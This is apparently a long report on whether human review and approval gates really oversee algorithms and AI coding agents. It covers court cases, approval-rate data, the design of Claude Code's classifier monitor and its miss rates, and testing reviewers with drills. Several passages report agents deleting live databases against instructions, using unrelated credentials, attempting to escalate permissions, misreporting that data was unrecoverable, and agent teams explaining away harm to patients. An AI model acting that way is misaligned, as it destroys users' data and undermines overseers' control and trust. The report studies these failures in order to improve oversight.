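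This trial shows that an algorithm can help people, which is different from showing that people can correct one. The county could not legally or practically let the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what it would have decided. They conclude that teams with the tool probably outperformed the tool alone. The teams had only minutes for each report, so good review does not always need much time.

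These workers differed most clearly from the professionals in Italy and Germany in the information they had. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI only facts that the professionals could also see. The professionals could disagree with its judgment, but could not know something it had missed. Information also mattered in an experiment with radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did.

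*Humanwashing* (2026) cites a less encouraging survey, by Vaccaro and colleagues, of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though combining them brought gains where the AI did not outperform people. So as systems improve, a reviewer who sees only what the system sees will find it harder to add anything. However, the survey is about overall performance, and a company may reasonably accept a slightly worse average in exchange for catching a rare disaster.

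### Review in name only

In all these experiments, the participants at least looked at the cases. Some companies have struggled to show that their reviewers did even that.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters, and Uber answered that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had not had a chance to give their side in person, and Uber had not established what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions and said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances.

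The court found that the company could not prove its reviewers had been careful, not that every reviewer had been careless. A company that records only who approved a decision will have the same difficulty. A driver's explanation could also have given the reviewers independent information, as callers did for Allegheny's screeners.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software at the American health insurer Cigna compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments, and passed the mismatches to company doctors to reject. Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former company doctors said they signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files.

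Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple technology to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. Patients would therefore have received the tests, but some would still have had to pay for them. Cigna's response also doesn't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgment in about a second.

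Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is the full-time work of about 70 doctors for those two months. Telling the doctors to concentrate therefore could not have turned Cigna's process into a real review. The company would have had to hire many more doctors, send them far fewer claims, or admit that software was making the decisions.

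Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a doctor or another qualified health professional to make those decisions. Doctors had already signed Cigna's denials, so the law will achieve little if an insurer can comply with a signature alone.

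In the Waymo case, a remote worker was available and answered, but gave incorrect information, and the car acted on it and passed a school bus. A company that measured only how quickly its staff replied could record such a case as a success.

More staff would not necessarily prevent this mistake, but a different procedure might. If a wrong "stop" delays the car by a minute and a wrong "go" endangers a child, the company could require a second worker to confirm only the "go". If each worker wrongly says "go" once in a hundred times and their errors are independent, both would do so once in 10,000 times. The second check would help very little if the bus's lights were hidden in the picture both workers saw.

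### Does a duty to review legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, sees failures like these as a reason to distrust human oversight as a remedy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask, and that the policies then do harm by making it acceptable to adopt flawed systems that would otherwise have met more resistance. When such a system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

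Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, raises some of the same concerns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that adding a person should not serve to deflect accountability, and that reviewers often lack the authority people assume they have. One of its examples is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, which set about 40% of grades lower than teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

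A more radical objection is that careful review defeats the purpose of automation. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that when a general-purpose AI takes over the analysis, checking it properly requires the time and expertise the AI was meant to free. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (2026), an AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which a reviewer then needs hours to correct. If a proper review took four hours, a single tool producing such reports continuously would keep 8 to 16 reviewers busy.

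A full review takes time, so companies can't expect both that and the full time saving from automation, but some saving may remain. If a person would have taken a week to write a report, spending four hours checking an automated one still saves most of the week. Problems start when a company promises its managers that it will save the whole week and promises its regulator that someone will spend four hours checking.

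*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, is more hopeful. It argues that oversight can be effective if an organisation designs the people's role, the technology and the working arrangements together, and then evaluates the result. On this view, the Cigna case shows what happens when nobody designs the reviewer's job, and is little evidence of what a doctor could do with a patient's file and ten minutes. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it, so support for its optimism has to come from studies like the child-protection trial.

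That trial is good evidence that people can usefully exercise judgment alongside an algorithm. It does not justify the policies Green criticises, because most employers who appoint a reviewer do not also run a randomised trial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory, and that little of it examines how people oversee AI at work. Given how often reviewers failed in the experiments, Green seems right that anyone who relies on human review should have to show that it works.

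### When review is more than a signature

The most useful thing a company can give a reviewer is a source of information that the system did not use, even a simple one. Allegheny's screeners had information from a phone call, and Uber's staff could have talked to the driver. But Citigroup's trader checked the order in a field that repeated the mistaken entry.

The reviewer must also know the rule that the system might have broken, and be able to overrule the system without much trouble. Allegheny's screeners still overruled it even though they sometimes had to persuade a supervisor, but a little extra effort discouraged online workers with less reason to care. On many review screens, people can approve a case with one click but must write an explanation to reject it. A company could require a short reason for both, or for neither.

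Reviewers need at least enough time to open the independent evidence and compare it with the system's answer. A company can measure how long that takes by watching a competent person do it. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but teams of social workers made good use of a few minutes. Beyond the minimum, extra time may help little. An employee who checks refunds using only the software's own summary will learn about as much in one minute as in five, but could learn a good deal from a minute with the customer's order history.

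## Should people approve each action of an AI agent, or only the exceptions?

An AI agent that works on software can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, such as reading files, running commands, editing code and altering a database. A person who properly checked every one would have time for little else. A company that uses such agents therefore has to choose which actions must wait for a person's approval and how to handle the rest.

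The strictest option is to require approval before every action. A slow reviewer can't be too late to stop an action, because the agent does nothing until the reviewer answers. But this delays the work and takes up the reviewer's attention. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a developer spends 15 seconds on each, the approvals take more than four hours, and the agent sits idle whenever the developer is away.

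Under exception review, the agent acts alone and calls a person only for unusual or risky cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million agent actions taken through the company's public interface and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and only the irreversible ones waited for approval, a developer would see about eight and could spend five minutes on each, or 40 minutes in total. This requires a reliable way to identify which actions are irreversible.

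A company can also have a second AI model check each action before it runs. The model answers quickly and doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the effect on cost and speed as small. But the model may let a harmful action through without any person seeing it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Anthropic thinks many users were approving requests without reading them.

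The approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Other figures in the later post are stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do object to things they can judge, although many of those rejections may concern taste rather than danger. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

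Anthropic also tested users' attention by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like alert fatigue, and it resembles the curve that Turan assumed for a simulated reviewer. But fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure, because testers who had seen few requests still approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some testers may not have understood the command, and all of them were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer responsible for a live customer database would probably do better, though the experiment didn't measure by how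 much.

The catch rate matters because it determines whether a gate is worth the interruption. If q is the chance that an action is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, H the harm and D the cost of the delay, asking is worthwhile when

q × c × H > D

Suppose one routine command in 10,000 would do $100,000 of damage. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful commands, each approval request prevents $1.36 of expected harm, more than the 83 cents that 30 seconds of a developer's time costs at $100 an hour. If they catch 5%, it prevents only 50 cents. Now suppose an agent is about to delete a production database that customers depend on, with a one in 100 chance that this is a $1m mistake. Even with a 5% catch rate, an approval request would prevent $500 of expected harm. Requests about routine commands may therefore do harm beyond wasting time, if they make reviewers less attentive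 to requests like this one.

### A second model as the checker

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces constant approval requests, sorts actions by how much damage they could do. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because developers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. A separate classifier model judges most other actions before they run.

The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode therefore checks actions automatically, with a form of exception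 review as a backup.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only the classifier or only the tester stopped, from which the rest follows:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. A company that adds a hurried human approval after a good automatic check may not realize how little protection the approval adds.

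Clearly dangerous commands are a fairly easy test, but it is harder to recognise when an agent trying to help has gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic collected 52 real actions like this from its employees' sessions, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

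In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users have information that the classifier lacks, because they know what they meant. The question "Did you want the shared history overwritten?" uses that knowledge much better than a request for permission to run a line of code.

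Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

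Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product as it prepared to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. At its competitor Cursor, Gomes and McPeak likewise argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that asking for approval too often creates its own safety problem because people stop reading carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

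### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in. It argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

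The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users keep watching, but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. As Anthropic acknowledges, software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release.

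Monitoring also requires the person to act before the damage is done. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Few people will watch every line of a run that long, and a destructive command can finish in seconds.

People were also less involved in complex work. On the public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The agent partly compensates by asking for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than users interrupted it. But an agent that is wrong about the situation and registers no doubt will not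 stop to ask.

### Amazon and the missing second approval

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was disrupted. According to the Financial Times, as covered in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes on its own. Kiro set out to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper reported that the tool had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes.

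Amazon blames user error and misconfigured access permissions, and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It also told journalists that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

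The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe an operator with more access than the job required. If Amazon is right, oversight failed when somebody set the permissions, before the agent acted. A request for approval inside Kiro would not have fixed that, because the person answering it had the excessive access.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It has not explained publicly what the reviewer sees. The rule adds a real second approval if the reviewer checks the proposed change. If the reviewer approves only the engineer's access, the engineer may be the only person who checks what an agent does with it.

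It is less clear what Amazon changed in its retail business. In March 2026 its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. It said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers do not need such a sign-off, and later called reports of new approval requirements false.

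Treadwell also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon has confirmed the peer review at AWS but denied that retail changes require senior sign-off. Treadwell may have described a plan that never became a rule, but the public statements don't make this clear.

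Amazon says that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A person decided whether to act on the AI's advice, as an approval gate requires, and still made the mistake. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date.

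### Replit and PocketOS

An agent can also do serious damage by acting without approval. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin said that the agent deleted the live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent then said, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

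PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database in a similar way on 24 April 2026. Its founder described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave access to everything else in the account.

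The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

The agent deleted the volume without asking Crane, although the project's rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. An approval gate would have given Crane a chance to stop the deletion, but perhaps not a very good one. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The agent later explained that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, though an AI's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. A reviewer who saw the same string and trusted the same assumption could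 easily have approved the command. The danger would have been much harder to miss if the approval request had described the target as "the live customer database and all its backups".

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick by almost any standard but was far too late to prevent the deletion. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the agent used the programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway eventually recovered the database and has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through that interface and to backups.

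With that delay in place, Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough. Railway gave people more time to intervene, which is a better remedy for this kind of mistake than asking customers to watch their agents more closely.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited to particular tasks. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion whether or not anyone was watching.

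### When every step looks harmless

Approving each action separately works badly when the harm comes from how the actions combine. An agent might delete an old backup to free up space and then convert the database to a new format. Each step is sensible on its own, but if the conversion fails, there is no backup to restore. A reviewer who sees the two requests an hour apart, among dozens of others, is unlikely to connect them.

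Harm from small actions can also add up. If a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, 400 refunds of $50 will cost $20,000 without anyone being asked. A limit on the daily total would catch this, as a limit on total exposure would have caught Knight Capital's millions of small orders. Automatic checkers can also evaluate several steps together. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

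The problem gets worse when several agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 had sepsis, the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

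Each team had eight coding agents and a manager agent that divided the job into eight parts. With three of the five models tested, the teams' software caught sepsis at a rate 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the other two, the difference was five points or less. The teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but the gaps were smaller. The model with the largest gap on sepsis had the smallest on news, so a company can't assume that a model that works safely in one team will work safely in another.

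Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why teams and single agents differed. Teams tested the finished software on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it would harm patients. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether a team had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the difference between single agents and teams disappeared. These behaviours explained much less of the difference on the news task.

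Srinivasan and colleagues then put approval gates inside the teams, so that a reviewing agent had to approve each part before the coding agent could finish it. The gates did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written statement of what the finished system had to do to be safe.

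The experiment tested only Claude models, and the safety lead was an AI agent, so it can't show how well a human would do that job. But the result resembles what happened at NATS, where each engineer worked on part of the repair and nobody was accountable for the whole incident. A company whose staff approve a team of agents' work piece by piece should also make someone responsible for testing the assembled result and give them the power to send any of it back.

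### Which actions should wait

Supporters and critics of greater autonomy for agents largely agree that people should check certain actions before an agent takes them. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Anthropic, which wants fewer approvals, still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. All of them worry about actions that are hard to reverse, affect many people or systems, or both.

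Two of the incidents that Anthropic says auto mode prevented inside the company could have had wide effects. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of computing work and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the other, an agent that needed only to read billing information tried to use a role with full control of the account. Using that role would have removed the limits on everything the agent did afterwards, so changes to permissions belong on the list too, even if they destroy nothing themselves.

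The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides that an action is dangerous enough to wait. An agent is badly placed to judge this alone, since the PocketOS agent got it wrong. A classifier is better, but Anthropic's missed about one in six of the real cases where an agent overstepped. Crane argues that the system receiving the command should enforce the rule, because it can hold a deletion regardless of the agent's judgment. Railway now does something like this with one of its commands for deleting stored files, which an AI agent cannot run without a human. Such a rule has to cover every route to the data, or an agent may find an unprotected one, as it did at PocketOS.

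Companies can also reduce the number of actions that need prior approval by delaying when some of them take effect. If a deletion takes effect after 48 hours, it can still be cancelled, so the agent can keep working while someone reviews the day's deletions together. The same approach can work for a bulk email or a large payment if the business can tolerate an hour's delay. Companies can then require prior approval only for the few actions that must happen immediately and can't be undone. Reviewers are more likely to read these requests if they see only a few.

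## How to test whether people can really intervene

After a company decides which actions must wait for a person, it still has to find out whether that person could stop one. Documents are a poor guide to this. Citigroup, for example, had a desk covering its orders on the morning of the mistaken sale, and three colleagues had reviewed the procedure behind the Optus outage.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist confirms that the system has a stop button and that staff have been told about automation bias. In an experiment, researchers watch staff oversee the system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs and step in when they should. The checklist is cheap, but a company can pass it even if its staff never intervene. The experiment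 measures oversight directly, but it needs people trained in such studies, and its results may not apply to other workplaces.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and running experiments where it leaves doubt. But a checklist seldom leaves doubt about a stop button that plainly exists, so records of everyday work are probably a better guide to where a company should test.

### What the clock leaves out

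Many teams track the time to acknowledge a case, which is how long it takes for somebody to take it on. By that measure, Optus responded fairly quickly, because it opened an incident soon after the second alert, but service did not return for another thirteen hours.

The time to act is a better measure, but it depends on when the clock starts and stops. A clock that starts at the alert misses the time taken to detect the problem. If it restarts whenever a case moves to another team, every team can meet its target while the case goes unsolved all day. An average of closed cases leaves out those still waiting, which are often the slowest. If a team closes 95 cases in five minutes each and leaves five untouched for six hours, the average for closed cases is still five minutes.

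The age of the oldest open case would expose those five. But one forgotten, harmless case can set the figure, and staff can lower it by closing that case without solving it. A company can guard against both problems by reporting the oldest case at each level of urgency and counting how many closed cases come back.

### Meeting the average and missing the window

Suppose a bank's operations team receives 200 escalated cases in a day, and its managers want an average response time of 15 minutes or less. Of the 200 cases, 180 are account queries that could wait until the next day. The other 20 are suspicious payments, which the bank releases 30 minutes after the alert and cannot recall. Twelve of the payments arrive at intervals during the day. The other eight arrive together at the evening handover, when one shift is leaving and the next is still logging in.

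| Cases | Number | Average response | Range | Acted on within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account queries | 180 | 8 min | 2–14 min | 180 |
| Payments during the day | 12 | 15 min | 10–25 min | 12 |
| Payments at the handover | 8 | 50 min | 40–60 min | 0 |

The team is too late for all eight payments at the handover, even though the average response time across all 200 cases is about ten minutes, well within the target. The average for the 20 payments alone is 29 minutes, which is still one minute inside the window.

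High percentiles are less likely to hide slow responses. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of cases get a response. Over all 200 cases, it is still no more than 25 minutes, because the eight payments the team reached too late make up only 4% of the total. The 99th percentile is at least 40 minutes, as is the 95th for payments alone. The most useful figure is simply the share of suspicious payments the team acted on before the bank released them, which was 60%.

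Percentiles are also useful only when there are many cases. The 99th percentile of 20 payments is just the slowest one. For rare and serious cases, a company does better to list every miss and find out why it happened.

According to SFMTA, the 31 calls city dispatchers made to Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout averaged about five minutes each, but one lasted 53 minutes.

### Is anyone reading the cases?

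Time spent per review is most useful for finding reviews that were too short. Once a company knows how long a proper check takes, it can count the reviews that took less time, which would have caught Cigna's 1.2-second refusals. A long review proves little, because the reviewer may have left the case open without reading it.

The override rate is even easier to misread. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independently the officers were judging. I agree, but the figure alone isn't enough to answer them, and the same is true of Claude Code's approval rate. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two teams each override 50 decisions, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. One team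 overrides exactly the 50 wrong decisions and leaves no errors. The other picks at random, correcting two or three errors but reversing 47 or 48 correct decisions, so about 95 cases end up wrong.

Override rates can also reflect what managers will tolerate. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The override rate alone is weak evidence of whether people can intervene, but a sudden change in it deserves investigation because it may follow a software update or a new manager.

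A company can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work stream to see whether reviewers catch them. The advantage of this test is that the company already knows the right answer. X-ray security screening uses a version called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed each one.

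The share of seeded errors caught can still mislead. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch them all, so the company must also count how many correct cases the reviewer rejects. The result also depends on which errors are seeded. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment were much better at spotting scrambled digits than broken rules, so a test that seeded only scrambled digits would have overstated their ability to catch errors. Small samples add uncertainty. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

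Seeding errors also changes how reviewers behave. If one case in 1,000 contains a real error and the company adds ten fake ones, reviewers see eleven errors instead of one. People tend to report more when there is more to find, so the catch rate from a month of testing will probably be higher than the rate after seeding stops. This is a good reason to seed errors permanently. The company then needs a separate control to cancel any seeded case that a reviewer approves, so that it doesn't pay fake invoices.

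### Reviewing under load and with time to spare

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 framework commissioned by Australia's government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. To check whether reviewers are within that limit, it recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time per review, the escalation and override rates, and the share of seeded errors caught. Each company has to find its own limit, and the share of seeded errors caught is the best guide. If reviewers catch 85% of seeded errors at four cases an hour, 83% at six and 60% at eight, the limit should be about six cases an hour.

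The framework also proposes testing reviewers directly. The company mixes invented failures, outputs it knows to be bad, and replays of past near misses in with ordinary approval requests. It already knows the right answers for the invented cases. For the near misses, someone first works out the right answer with enough time and resources, and the company then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

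A company could extend this test to find out why reviewers miss things. It could invent 80 bad cases, mix a random half into a normal day's work, and give the other half to similar reviewers with no time limit. Suppose the unhurried reviewers catch 36 of their 40 and the busy ones catch 22. The workload then accounts for roughly 14 of the missed cases, and more staff or fewer cases might prevent those misses. Catching the four that the unhurried reviewers missed would take better information or training. If both groups caught 22, hiring more reviewers would waste money.

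Reviewers with few cases and no deadline may guess that they are being tested and pay closer attention, so part of the gap between them and busy reviewers could come from alertness rather than extra time. If the test uses historical cases and both groups rely on the same faulty document, both will miss the same error and the company will see no gap. Nokia's old procedure for the Optus upgrade passed three ordinary reviews, and it might have passed an unhurried one for the same reason.

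In another of the framework's tests, reviewers look at a sample of finished work and reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. The company measures how accurate they are, how long they take, which handoffs between agents they miss and how confident they feel. People who can't tell where to intervene even when they know the outcome are unlikely to be able to while the system is running. The security analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' field test often couldn't explain even their right answers, so they would probably have done badly on this test.

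### Drills

Seeded errors test whether reviewers notice a problem, but a drill is needed to test whether staff can then reach the right person, get a decision and stop the system. The framework lists the powers that reviewers need over AI agents, including stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to tools, rolling back actions that have not yet taken effect and switching to manual operation. A drill should test each of these with the passwords and phone numbers that staff would use in a real incident. NATS learned during a national flight disruption that it would have trouble verifying its engineer's password, a problem that a drill could have revealed earlier.

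Drills are most informative when they are unannounced and held at awkward times. Citigroup's error came on a public holiday, six minutes after one desk had handed its monitoring to another. NATS's system failed on a bank holiday, Optus's outage began just after midnight, and San Francisco lost power on the Saturday before Christmas. Office hours, nine to five from Monday to Friday, make up 24% of the week, so a company that drills only then leaves the rest untested.

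The clock should start when the organiser plants the fault, so that the result includes the time taken to detect it. It should stop when the system has stopped, which may be some time after somebody presses the stop button. According to the framework, any helpers that a supervising agent has launched can keep running after staff shut that agent down. Where a halt would do damage, the organiser can use a copy of the system or a small part of the live one, and somebody who knows about the drill should be ready to call it off.

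A few successful drills are only weak evidence that people can intervene. If a company runs one drill a month for a year and all twelve succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A single failure can be more useful, because it may expose a problem that is easy to fix, such as an out-of-date phone number.

It is much less certain that drills make people faster in a real emergency. The EDPS points to research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards, although Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that training does not prevent it. Both findings concern noticing errors, not stopping systems quickly. SFMTA has asked California to make driverless-car companies test their emergency plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road, but it gives no figures for how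 much time such exercises save. The stronger argument for drills is that they reveal faults in the arrangements, which is useful even if people get no faster.

Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, reveal only some of those faults. They can reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to stop the system, but not how long it would take to reach those managers at three in the morning, because everyone is already in the room.

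### What the law requires

Most rules on human oversight require that people be able to intervene but don't specify how soon. The main European example is in the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Companies that provide high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 sets no maximum response time and no minimum share of errors caught. Its one numerical requirement is that two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

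None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards as one of the reasons.

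Those standards are supposed to define "effective" in terms an auditor can check. Until they exist, as Langer and colleagues point out, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can afterwards justify whatever it did.

The EDPS's 2025 guidance, which is not a legal interpretation, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: operators need a means of intervening, the information to judge a decision, the power to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. It recommends regular outside audits that examine how heavily operators rely on the system and whether they have enough time. It also suggests that operators record their own judgment before they see the system's. It doesn't define "enough time" in minutes, which is reasonable for guidance that covers everything from welfare claims to medical scans.

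Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A person affected by a significant decision of that kind can contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act sets no minimum time that a human must spend on a decision. In practice, someone may check the quality of the human review only after a complaint, as the Amsterdam court did in the case of Uber's drivers.

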